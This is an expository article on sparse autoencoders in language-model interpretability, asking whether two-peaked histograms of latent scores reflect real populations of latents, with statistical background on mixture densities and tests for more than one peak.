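# Two-peaked feature scores in interpretability: distinct populations or artifacts of training and measurement

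## Sparse autoencoders and the scores given to their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. The SAE rewrites that activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope these directions are easier to understand than the model's own neurons. Dictionaries run from a few hundred entries to many millions, and the large ones are too big to study by hand. Researchers therefore compute a score for each entry, such as how often it fires or whether a second training run finds it again, and plot the scores in a histogram. Published histograms of several such scores show two peaks, but this alone does not establish that the entries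 under one peak are good and the rest are failures.

### What an SAE computes

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model with a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons and gives each property its own direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of a layer of 512 neurons.

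Call the activation $x$. Each entry in the dictionary, or latent, has an encoder direction $e_i$, a bias $b_i$ (a single number) and a decoder direction $d_i$. All the latents share one further bias vector, $b$. The encoder computes how strongly each latent responds:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + b_i\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is active, or fires, when $z_i$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

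$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small. In the original design the loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction penalizes inaccuracy, while the sum of the $z_i$, known as the L1 penalty, pushes the latents toward zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. Without some penalty that encourages sparsity, the SAE could use hundreds of latents for every token, and the decomposition would explain little.

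The L1 penalty makes latents respond too weakly. Suppose one latent alone has to reproduce an activation of length $c$ along its own decoder direction, which has length one. The loss is $(c - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and for $c$ above $\lambda/2$ it is smallest at $z = c - \lambda/2$, so the latent's response is too small by a fixed $\lambda/2$ whenever it fires. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Jumping Ahead* that shrinking the encoder and enlarging the decoder by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Designers usually prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length one.

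Later designs impose sparsity in other ways. The encoder of a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest responses to each input and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled this design up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the $n \times k$ largest responses across $n$ inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU, the design in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold below which its response becomes zero, and its penalty counts the active latents regardless of how strongly they fire.

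### Latents and features

Much of the literature calls the learned units "features", which obscures the difference between a latent and a feature. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. A latent is a component of the SAE, consisting of a detector, which determines when the latent fires, and a decoder direction, which determines what it writes. A feature is a property of the model's own representations or behaviour, which a latent may or may not capture.

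The correspondence between latents and concepts is often not one to one. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) in a dictionary of 512 latents and three in a dictionary of 4,096, an effect called splitting. In absorption, a latent for a general property does not fire on some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific latent fires instead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of the tokens beginning with S but fails on an arbitrary 5%.

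Each point in a histogram of scores therefore represents one latent. A feature that splits into three latents contributes three points, and a feature that the SAE missed contributes none. Even if the histogram had two completely separate peaks, they would be two groups of latents, and concluding that the model's features also form two groups would require a further argument.

### The scores

Firing frequency is the fraction of tokens on which a latent is active. It is also called density. If the evaluation text has $T$ tokens, the firing frequency of latent $i$ is

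$$\omega_i = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } z_i > 0}{T}$$

Bricken and colleagues report that latents typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so they plot the histogram of frequencies on a logarithmic scale. A dead latent never fires on the evaluation data, so its frequency is zero and can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no steps to prevent it, and 7% in their largest SAE when they did.

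Whether a latent counts as dead depends partly on the text used to test it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, in 256-token passages, and 15% of the latents never fired. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, with passages of the same length, 1% never fired.

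Maximum cosine similarity (MCS) measures whether another dictionary contains a similar direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a latent with decoder direction $d_i$ and a second dictionary with directions $d'_1, d'_2, \dots$,

$$\mathrm{MCS}_i = \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

A latent's MCS depends on which dictionary it is compared with. Huben (2023), in *Research Update: Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Bimodal*, compared small dictionaries with larger ones, while other researchers compare dictionaries of equal size. The comparison is also asymmetric. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* uses dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents as an example: scoring the larger against the smaller yields 1,536 scores, and the reverse yields 768. MCS also ignores the encoder. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents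 can have identical decoder directions but never fire together, or have perpendicular decoder directions but fire in perfect proportion.

The reappearance rate extends the comparison to many training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. They picked one SAE as the anchor and asked, for each of its latents, how many of the other $N = 95$ contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

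$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with } \mathrm{MCS}_i \ge 0.7}{N}$$

A latent with a match in 57 of the 95 has a rate of 0.6. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is 0.95 or above and unstable if it is 0.05 or below.

The alignment score is the inner product of a latent's encoder and decoder directions, $a_i = e_i \cdot d_i$, so computing it requires no second SAE and no text. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) prefer it to the cosine between the two directions because it depends on their lengths in the same way the SAE does. For example, doubling $e_i$ and halving $d_i$ changes neither the reconstruction nor $a_i$. If we ignore the biases and the other latents, the score determines how the latent responds to an activation that lies exactly along its decoder direction, $x = c\,d_i$ with $c$ positive. When $a_i$ is positive, the latent's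 activation is $c\,a_i$ and its contribution to the reconstruction is $a_i x$. A score of 1 therefore means that the latent reproduces its own direction exactly, and a score of zero or below means that it does not respond to that direction.

An invented latent in a space of two dimensions shows how this score and MCS come apart. Let its encoder direction be $(0.5, 1.0)$ and its decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one. The alignment score is

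$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 1.0 \times 0.8 = 1.1$$

so the latent overshoots its own direction by a tenth. Now let a second dictionary contain the unit directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, -1)$. Their cosines with $(0.6, 0.8)$ are 0.6, 0.96 and −0.8, and the MCS is the largest of these, 0.96. If the encoder direction were $(0.8, -0.6)$ instead, the alignment score would fall to $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, while the MCS would stay at 0.96. On one score the altered latent looks excellent and on the other it looks like a failure.

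The automatic interpretability score takes the most compute of the five and depends least directly on the SAE's own computations. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. A judge, also a language model, then uses the explanation to predict which passages in a new set will make the latent fire. In SAEBench the score is the share of correct predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. It uses 19 short windows of text around places where the latent fires and 10 random windows, with 15 of the 29 used to write the explanation and 14 for the test. If the judge gets 12 of the 14 right, the latent scores 0.86. But if all 10 random windows are in the test and the latent fires on none of them, a judge that always predicts no firing still scores 10/14, or 0.71.

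Other versions of the score measure somewhat different things. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues distinguish detection, in which the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the latent, from fuzzing, in which it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate it. An explanation that names the right token but misses the context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. The paper also describes a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6.

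A high score is also weak evidence that a latent captures something the model has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, held parts of the SAE at random values and still got an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Bricken and colleagues had earlier trained an SAE on a language model whose weights they had shuffled. The SAE's latents had a higher median score than those from the real model, because many of them fired on a single token, which is easy to explain. So the score partly reflects how simple a latent's firing pattern is.

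### What depends on the two peaks

A researcher who sees two peaks may discard the latents under one of them. Bricken and colleagues excluded a cluster of very rarely firing latents from one of their analyses because it appeared to be an artifact of training.

Another response is to report the share of latents that score high. Huben speculated that the latents with high MCS were the "real" features. They made up more than 90% of a 256-latent dictionary but less than 25% of a 4,096-latent one, although the larger dictionary had more of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Readers can easily mistake such a figure for the fraction of a dictionary worth trusting, which is a much stronger claim than the matching supports.

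The split can also lead to a new training method. Brzozowski and Chung took low alignment scores as a sign of uninterpretable artifacts and redesigned the encoder so that every latent has an alignment score of exactly 1. This goes further than filtering because it prevents a low-scoring group from forming. If the low-scoring latents were useful, the new SAE's alignment scores would not show it.

All of these decisions run together three questions that need separate answers:

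- **Are there two peaks?** This is a question about the distribution of one score over one dictionary. A histogram can show a dip by chance or because of where its bins fall, and statistical tests can help to rule that out.
- **Are there two populations?** Latents form a population if they share a cause or a kind, as opposed to merely sitting in the same range of a continuous scale. The same histogram can be compatible with either.
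- **Is one of them broken?** This needs a standard. A latent might fail to improve the reconstruction, to have an explanation or to come back in another run, and failing at one of these does not imply failing at the others.

The individual unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied almost never reappear from one run to the next, and removing them has little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Together, though, they span much the same region of activation space in each run, which would be surprising if they were only noise.

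## Peaks, mixture components and populations are different things

"Two groups of latents", said of a histogram with two humps, could mean that the density of the score has two peaks, that the density is a weighted sum of two simpler densities, or that the dictionary contains two kinds of latent. The first claim does not imply the second, the second does not imply the third, and two kinds of latent need not produce two peaks.

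The density of a score is the curve whose area over any interval is the probability that a latent's score falls there. It describes the scores a training procedure tends to produce, and the histogram of one trained dictionary is an estimate of it. A mode is a local peak of the density, where the curve is higher than at the points just around it. A flat top counts as one mode, and so does an end of the range where the curve rises without limit.

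A density $f$ is a mixture of two components, $f_1$ and $f_2$, when

$$f(x) = p\,f_1(x) + (1-p)\,f_2(x)$$

for some weight $p$ between 0 and 1. One way to draw from a mixture is to toss a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, then draw from $f_1$ after heads and from $f_2$ after tails.

Features belong to the same population because they share a cause or are of the same kind, not because of the shape of the score density. For example, all the latents that stopped learning early in training would form a population, whatever their scores were.

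Phoneticians face the same problem when they infer categories of speech sound from peaks in their measurements. In *Modal logic*, Durvasula (2026) distinguishes the observed distribution, the abstract mixture behind it, and the underlying distribution of each category. To get from the data to the categories, a researcher has to infer the mixture from the data and then the categories from the mixture, and either step can fail.

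### Two populations under one peak

Suppose that two populations have normal (bell-shaped) distributions of scores with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, that their means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are a distance $d$ apart, and that each makes up half of the total. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the means. The mixture is symmetric about $m$, so its slope there is zero, and $m$ is either the top of a hump or the bottom of a valley. The second derivative determines which. For a normal density $\varphi$ with mean $\mu$,

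$$\varphi''(x) = \frac{\varphi(x)}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right)$$

so the curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward outside it. The midpoint is $d/2$ from both means, and the two densities have the same height there. The mixture's second derivative is therefore

$$f''(m) = \frac{\varphi(m)}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{d^2}{4\sigma^2} - 1\right)$$

which is positive exactly when $d > 2\sigma$. In that case $m$ is a valley with a peak on each side. When $d < 2\sigma$, $m$ is itself a peak, and it is the only one. A second peak on one side would have a mirror image on the other, making three, and a mixture of two normals on a single scale never has more than two. At exactly $2\sigma$ the second derivative is zero, but the fourth derivative shows that $m$ is still a peak. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, give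 this argument and trace the result to a paper of 1904.

The valley is shallow at first. Its floor is only 13% lower than the peaks when the means are 2.5 standard deviations apart, and 36% lower when they are 3 standard deviations apart.

The difference in average height between men and women is too small to produce two peaks, though statistics textbooks often use human height as an example of a two-peaked distribution. Schilling and colleagues checked the example against a US national health survey of people in their twenties. The men had a mean of 69.3 inches and a standard deviation of 2.92, and the women had a mean of 64.1 and a standard deviation of 2.75. The means are 5.2 inches apart, but they would have to be about 6.1 inches apart to produce a second peak. An equal mixture of the two normal distributions has a single broad peak, with between 8.3% and 9.3% of people in each of the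 six one-inch bins from 64 to 69 inches.

Yet photographs of students lined up by height do show two peaks. In the best-known one, from 1975, the men's and women's means were 5.6 inches apart, less than the 6.05 inches or so needed to produce two peaks. Schilling and colleagues suggest that chance variation easily splits a nearly flat top into two humps, and that students like to round their heights to popular values such as six feet. A 1914 photograph of 175 students also looks two-peaked, although all of them were men and their college had measured them in their stocking feet. In the textbook example, the conclusion that there are two groups is true, but the difference between the groups does not explain the peaks it was drawn from.

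A larger sample would smooth away the accidental humps, but it would not produce a separate peak for each sex, because the density has only one peak. Durvasula points out that a test for the number of peaks is useless in such a case at any sample size, so failing to find a second peak is not evidence of a single category. But Durvasula goes too far in also dismissing every other statistical sign of two categories below the threshold. A mixture of two different normals is never normal, even when it has one peak, so a large enough sample can show that a single normal does not fit. Concluding from this that there are two categories, however, requires assuming that each category is normal.

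### Unequal groups

*The Topography of Multivariate Normal Mixtures* (Ray and Lindsay, 2005) gives the conditions for two peaks when the groups differ in size and spread. If the spreads are equal, the means must still be more than 2 standard deviations apart, and each group's share of the total must also be close enough to one half. Solving their condition for the minimum separation gives 2.7 standard deviations when the smaller group makes up 30% of the total, 3.3 when it makes up 10%, and 4.1 when it makes up 1%. A rare kind of latent could therefore have a mean score three standard deviations from that of the other latents without producing a separate peak.

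Unequal spreads change the threshold again. Let $s = \sigma_2/\sigma_1$ be the ratio of the two standard deviations. No choice of weights gives two peaks if

$$\frac{(\mu_2-\mu_1)^2}{\sigma_1^2} \le \frac{2(1-s^2+s^4)^{3/2} - (2s^6-3s^4-3s^2+2)}{s^2}$$

At $s = 1$ the right-hand side is 4, which is the 2-standard-deviation rule. At $s = 2$ it is 5.94, so the means must be more than 2.44 of the narrower group's standard deviations apart. When the spreads differ, a second peak appears most easily if the narrower group is also the smaller one, because a narrow component has a tall peak for its size. By Schilling and colleagues' calculations for $s = 2$, the means must be about 2.9 of the narrower group's standard deviations apart if that group has 30% of the weight, 3.2 if it has 50% and 3.6 if it has 70%.

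In more than one dimension, peaks can even outnumber components. Ray and Lindsay construct a mixture of two normals on a plane that has three peaks. Both components are long and thin, they lie at right angles, and the highest peak forms where they cross. The same could happen in a plot of latents on two scores. Ray and Lindsay also found fewer peaks than components in real data. They fitted a mixture of three normals to four measurements of Egyptian skulls from three periods, with 30 skulls per period, and the fitted density had one peak.

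### One continuous cause and two peaks

Two peaks can also arise without two populations. Pick an angle $\theta$ at random between 0 and 90 degrees, with every angle equally likely, and record $x = \sin^2\theta$. The probability of a result below $x$ is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{x}$, and differentiating this gives the density

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}}, \qquad 0 < x < 1$$

which statisticians call the Beta(½, ½) distribution. It is lowest at $x = ½$ and rises without limit toward 0 and 1. About 20% of the results fall below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9, but only 6% fall between 0.45 and 0.55.

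The peaks appear because $\sin^2\theta$ changes slowly near 0 and 90 degrees, so many different angles give almost the same value, even though the angles themselves don't fall into two kinds. The formula for a latent's score can crowd values together in the same way.

Competition can also produce two peaks. Clifton, Braun and Abrams (2018), in *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic ornaments*, modelled the evolution of burdensome ornaments such as horns and antlers. In the model, a male's reproductive prospects depend partly on how close his ornament is to the best size for his own health, and partly on how it compares with the average ornament around him. Together these effects create two locally best sizes, one large and one small, and selection splits even a population of equally healthy males between them.

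Clifton and colleagues then let health vary, so that the best size for each male followed a single bell curve. The ornament sizes still usually had two peaks. In two simulations, the order of the males by ornament size closely matched their order by health, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.9998. A biologist could reasonably call the large-horned and small-horned males two populations, since each group sits at its own equilibrium, but it would be a mistake to infer that the males also divide into a healthy group and a sick group. A claim of two populations therefore has to specify what the members of each are supposed to share.

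### Why components need outside evidence

Finding two components may sound like a discovery about the latents, but anyone can split any density into components. Choose a function $w(x)$ with values between 0 and 1, and write

$$f(x) = w(x)f(x) + \big(1-w(x)\big)f(x)$$

Let $p$ be the area under the first term, and choose $w$ so that $p$ is neither 0 nor 1. Dividing the first term by $p$ and the second by $1-p$ turns both into densities, so $f$ is a mixture of them with weights $p$ and $1-p$. A different $w$ gives a different mixture.

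The flat density between 0 and 1, for instance, is an equal mixture of a flat density on the lower half and a flat density on the upper half, but also of the rising density $2x$ and the falling density $2(1-x)$. A score of 0.3 certainly belongs to the lower component in the first description, but has a 30% chance of belonging to the rising component in the second. In general, $w(x)$ is the probability that a latent with score $x$ belongs to the first group. Every choice of $w$ gives the same histogram, so no amount of data on the score alone can determine $w$.

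Researchers usually require the components to be normal, which makes the decomposition unique but dependent on that assumption. Ray and Lindsay note that when a mixture of two normals fits the data well but has only one peak, the data could come from two groups with normal distributions or from one group whose distribution is not normal. For height, a record of each person's sex settles which explanation is right. For latents, the equivalent would be some property, measured without using the score, that separates the same two groups.

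Even with normal components, counting components and counting peaks can give different answers on the same data. Clifton and colleagues tested 23 published sets of ornament sizes. Two or more normals described the data better than one in 13 of them, but tests rejected a single peak in only seven, partly because many of the samples were small. *Exploring polymorphisms in B-DNA helical conformations*, a study of DNA shapes, first checks whether two normals fit better than one and then whether the fitted pair has two peaks. If the pair has only one, the study considers a single normal often good enough for practical purposes.

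### The dispute over hypertension

In the 1950s and 1960s, the British physicians Robert Platt and George Pickering argued over whether essential hypertension, high blood pressure that no other disease explains, was a separate disease. Platt considered it a distinct inherited condition, while Pickering considered it the upper end of a continuous range. The argument began over whether the distribution of blood pressure had one peak or two, according to Zanchetti's essay review of *Platt versus Pickering* (1985), a collection of their papers.

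Platt started from the patients he saw in hospital. Their illness followed a recognizable course, caused characteristic damage and ran in families. He proposed that a single dominant gene might be responsible. *The Pickering-Platt debate* (Pearce, 2025) quotes his view that there were two populations, one whose blood pressure rises significantly in middle age and another whose pressure rises very little.

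Platt's data came from patients' brothers and sisters, a sensible group in which to look for two peaks. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant gene, about half the children inherit it, and two groups with similar spreads are most likely to show two peaks when they are the same size. In the general population, carriers of a rare gene would be too few to form a second peak.

Pickering relied on measurements of people in the wider community. He argued that blood pressure varied continuously because many genes influenced it, and that any line between normal and high was arbitrary. He wrote that doctors could make the disease "as common or as rare as we wish" by moving the line. Platt's last paper covered 350 siblings of 178 patients, and Pickering pointed out that a sample of that size could show any number of peaks by chance.

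Pickering's evidence was also open to dispute. He had more data, but he had adjusted the readings for age and sex, and Platt found a different number of peaks when he recalculated the original figures. The two also argued about digit preference, the habit of favouring certain numbers when recording blood pressure, which can create false peaks and dips.

Edmond Murphy criticized this kind of inference in his 1964 paper *One Cause? Many Causes?*. In a passage that Durvasula quotes, he accepted that researchers can predict outcomes from a known mechanism, but warned that inferring a mechanism from outcomes is much harder and riskier. Two causes with large and distinct effects will often produce two peaks, but inferring two causes from two peaks requires ruling out everything else that could have produced the peaks, including chance.

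Murphy drew 12 histograms, each from 50 random values of a single normal distribution, to show how easily chance produces two peaks. Schilling and colleagues counted about eight that were irregular enough to pass for bimodal. At that rate, seeing two peaks in a sample of 50 multiplies the odds in favour of two populations by at most 1.5, even if two populations always produce two peaks. Chance is a much smaller problem for a dictionary of 100,000 latents, but larger samples don't rule out other explanations, such as a formula that crowds scores together or competition during training.

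Later evidence mostly favoured Pickering. *Some Factors Affecting Morbidity and Mortality in Hypertension* reports that blood pressures in the general population form a smooth curve with a long tail of high values and no sign of two peaks. People who developed coronary heart disease over the following 14 years had higher average pressures, but the two groups overlapped so much that no reading clearly belonged to just one. Geneticists have since found more than 500 places in the genome that each affect blood pressure slightly. Pearce takes this as limited support for Platt, but Pickering's account predicted many small effects.

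Zanchetti, who attended two of the conferences where doctors debated the question, attributes most doctors' change of opinion to two findings other than the shape of the curve. The risk of cardiovascular disease rose steadily with blood pressure, and trials showed that lowering the pressure helped patients however doctors achieved it. Both findings gave doctors reason to treat blood pressure as a matter of degree, though neither proved that every patient had the same underlying condition.

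Platt eventually said that he had never offered the single gene as more than a hypothesis, and that the real question was whether two or more populations existed. Pickering conceded that a small group of patients might owe their condition to one gene, but he thought a specific biochemical fault would be a better way to identify them than irregularities in the distribution curve. *Harnessing the power of genomics in hypertension* reports support for the many-gene theory, but also notes the discovery of rare disorders in which a single gene causes high blood pressure. Patients with these disorders form distinct populations in Platt's sense, within a distribution that has one peak.

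## Testing for more than one peak

Murphy's histograms showed that 50 values drawn from a normal distribution can easily form two humps by chance. To test for a second peak, statisticians choose a measure of how two-peaked a sample looks, work out how large it tends to be when the density has only one peak, and compare the sample's value with that. Three common measures are the dip, the critical bandwidth and the excess mass.

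### The dip test

The cumulative distribution function $F(x)$ is the share of latents that score $x$ or less, and its slope is the density. If the density has one peak, $F$ gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, so it has the shape of a single stretched S. Two peaks give two S-shapes joined end to end. The dip, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced, measures how far a sample is from a single S:

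$$D = \min_{G \in \mathcal{U}} \; \max_x \; |F_n(x) - G(x)|$$

Here $F_n$ is the cumulative distribution of the sample, a step function that rises by $1/n$ at each of the $n$ scores, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all cumulative distributions with one peak. The maximum is the largest vertical gap between $F_n$ and a candidate $G$, and the minimum is the smallest such gap over all candidates in $\mathcal{U}$.

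An algorithm finds this best $G$ without trying every candidate. Left of the peak, it uses the highest convex curve that stays below the staircase, like a string pulled tight underneath it. Right of the peak, it uses the lowest concave curve that stays above the staircase, and a straight segment joins the two curves. Greene, Finak and Gottardo (2018), in *Selective Clustering Annotated using Modes of Projections*, note that both curves are quick to compute and need no tuning. A histogram, by contrast, requires choosing a bin width.

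For example, the six scores 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 form two clumps. The best single-peaked fit is the uniform distribution from −3 to 13, whose cumulative distribution on that range is $G(x) = (x+3)/16$. At $x = 2$, the empirical cumulative distribution of the scores is 1/2 and $G$ is 5/16. Just before $x = 8$, the empirical distribution is still 1/2 and $G$ is 11/16. Both gaps are 3/16, and no gap elsewhere is larger.

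No other single-peaked curve does better. Suppose that $G$ stays within $D$ of the staircase. It has to climb by at least $\tfrac12 - 2D$ across each clump, which is 2 units wide, so its average slope there is at least $(\tfrac12 - 2D)/2$. Since the slope of $G$ can only rise before the peak and fall after it, $G$ must be at least that steep all the way across the 6-unit gap. But it can climb by at most $2D$ in the gap, where the staircase is flat. Therefore

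$$6 \times \frac{\tfrac12 - 2D}{2} \le 2D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \ge \tfrac{3}{16} = 0.1875$$

For two such clumps of width $w$ separated by a gap $g$, the same argument gives $D = \frac14 \cdot \frac{g}{w+g}$. As the clumps narrow or move apart, $D$ approaches 0.25, the largest possible dip according to Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*.

The limit arises because $G$ has one peak and can jump only there. If half the scores are exactly 0 and half exactly 1, $F$ has two jumps of one half, and $G$ must pass through at least one of them without jumping. The closest fit passes through the middle of that jump, a quarter away from each end. If the smaller clump holds a share $p$ of the scores, $G$ jumps at the larger clump and the dip is $p/2$. A tight, distant group with 10% of the latents therefore gives a dip of 0.05.

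### The flat distribution as the standard of comparison

To judge whether a dip is too large to be due to chance, a researcher needs a single-peaked density to compare it with. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution. They describe it as asymptotically the least favourable case, meaning that in large samples no other single-peaked density tends to produce larger dips by chance. (Mächler notes that this is not quite true for finite samples.) The p-value is the share of uniform samples of size $n$ with a dip at least as large as the observed one. In one of Hartigan and Hartigan's examples, with 63 values, the dip is 0.0595 and the p-value is 0.087, so the evidence for a second peak is weak. For the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, only 21 of Mächler's 10,000 uniform samples had a dip as large as the observed one.

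This choice makes the test cautious. In uniform samples, the dip $D$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In samples from a density with a rounded peak that falls away quickly on both sides, it shrinks faster than that. Hartigan and Hartigan proved this for one peak, and Greene and colleagues extended the result to several. Most real single-peaked data are of the second kind, so their dips fall further below the threshold as the sample grows. The false alarm rate is then close to zero instead of the nominal 5%, but the test also misses some real second peaks.

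### Critical bandwidth

Bernard Silverman's test, from 1981, starts from a smoothed histogram. Place a small normal curve of standard deviation $h$ on each score $X_i$ and average them:

$$\hat f_h(x) = \frac{\varphi_h(x - X_1) + \dots + \varphi_h(x - X_n)}{n}$$

where $\varphi_h$ is the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation $h$. The width $h$ is the bandwidth. A small bandwidth leaves a peak at nearly every score, while a large one merges them all into a single hump. With normal curves the number of peaks never increases as $h$ grows, so there is a smallest bandwidth at which only one peak remains. This is the critical bandwidth $h_1$, and a large value means that it takes a lot of smoothing to remove the second peak.

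The rule from the previous section shows what $h_1$ measures. Take two equal normal populations with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $d$ apart. Smoothing raises each standard deviation to $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + h^2}$, and the peaks merge when $d$ is twice that. In a large sample, therefore,

$$h_1 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d^2}{4} - \sigma^2}$$

which is $0.75\sigma$ when the means are $2.5\sigma$ apart and $1.12\sigma$ when they are $3\sigma$ apart.

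Silverman obtained a p-value by bootstrap, which means simulating new samples from an estimate made from the data. The steps are:

1. Smooth the data with bandwidth $h_1$, which gives a density that has only just lost its second peak.
2. Draw a new sample of $n$ values from that density, and shrink the values slightly so that smoothing has not increased their variance.
3. Find the critical bandwidth of the new sample, and repeat a few hundred times.
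4. Take as the p-value the share of new samples whose critical bandwidth is at least $h_1$.

The same procedure works for any number of peaks $k$, using the smallest bandwidth $h_k$ that leaves at most $k$.

Peter Hall and Matthew York showed in 2001 that this bootstrap does not give the right error rate even in very large samples. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2019) describes Hall and York's two repairs. The first is to count only the peaks inside a fixed interval, because a few extreme values in the tails can otherwise determine $h_1$. The second is to multiply $h_1$ by a correction factor before comparing it with the simulated bandwidths. For a test at the 5% level, the factor is 1.13, using the formula reproduced in *multimode* (Ameijeiras-Alonso et al., 2018). The correction works only for testing one peak against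 more than one.

### Excess mass

The third measure looks for intervals that contain more scores than their length would justify. Fix a density level $\lambda$, choose $k$ separate intervals, and add up the share of scores in each interval minus $\lambda$ times its length. The largest total that any choice of $k$ intervals can reach is the excess mass $E_k(\lambda)$. The test statistic is the most that a second interval can add:

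$$\Delta = \max_\lambda \big[E_2(\lambda) - E_1(\lambda)\big]$$

For the six scores above, the maximum is at $\lambda = 1/16$. Two intervals, one on each clump, cover all the scores with a total length of 4, so $E_2 = 1 - 4/16 = 3/4$. A single interval over everything has length 10 and gives $1 - 10/16 = 3/8$, and an interval over one clump also gives 3/8. The difference is 3/8, twice the dip of 3/16. In a test of one peak against more than one, the excess mass statistic is always exactly twice the dip.

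The original excess mass test also used the uniform distribution for comparison, so it was equally cautious. In 1998 Ming-Yen Cheng and Peter Hall found a better standard. They showed that in large samples from a density $f$ with a single peak at $x_0$, the behaviour of $\Delta$ depends on $f$ only through $|f''(x_0)|/f(x_0)^3$, which describes how sharply the top of the peak curves. For a normal density this quantity equals $2\pi$. Their test estimates this quantity from the data, then simulates from a density with the same value. That density is normal if the estimate is $2\pi$, beta if it is smaller and a rescaled Student t if it is larger.

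Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use the excess mass as their statistic and simulate from the data smoothed at the critical bandwidth, after adjusting the curvature at each peak and valley. Unlike Cheng and Hall's beta and t densities, the smoothed data can be lopsided if the original data are. The combined test also works for any number of peaks.

The excess mass can miss a third peak. Greene and colleagues note that a third interval adds nothing to the excess mass if the smallest peak is lower than the valley between the two larger ones. As an alternative, they split the sorted scores in two at each possible point, compute a dip for each part, and look for the split that leaves both parts closest to having one peak.

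### Error rates and power

Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues compared the tests on 25 invented densities, drawing 500 samples of each size from each density. The table gives results at the 5% level. The first column of results shows the range of false alarm rates over ten single-peaked densities, with 1,000 values per sample. The other two show how often each test detected a real second peak in samples of 200 values. The second peak is broad and holds about half the values in one density, while in the other it is narrow and holds only 5%.

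| Test | False alarms | Broad second peak detected | 5% second peak detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip | 0–0.2% | 49% | 0% |
| Silverman | 0–0.8% | 3% | 37% |
| Hall and York | 2.8–11.8% | 91% | 100% |
| Cheng and Hall | 1.0–11.2% | 93% | 5% |
| Combined | 2.0–5.2% | 75% | 28% |

The dip test and Silverman's test almost never gave a false alarm, but they missed many real peaks. Of the other three, only the combined test never had a false-alarm rate much above 5%. Hall and York's test detected the small peak far more often than the others, but it had the advantage of being given the interval to search.

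The dip test misses the small peak because its formula limits how large a dip a small group can produce. Even if both groups were single points, a group with 5% of the values would produce a dip of only 0.025. Scaling the 63-value example by $\sqrt{n}$ suggests that with 200 values, a dip must be about 0.033 just to reach a p-value of 0.09. In a small sample, the dip test can therefore easily overlook a rare kind of latent, even one with its own clear peak.

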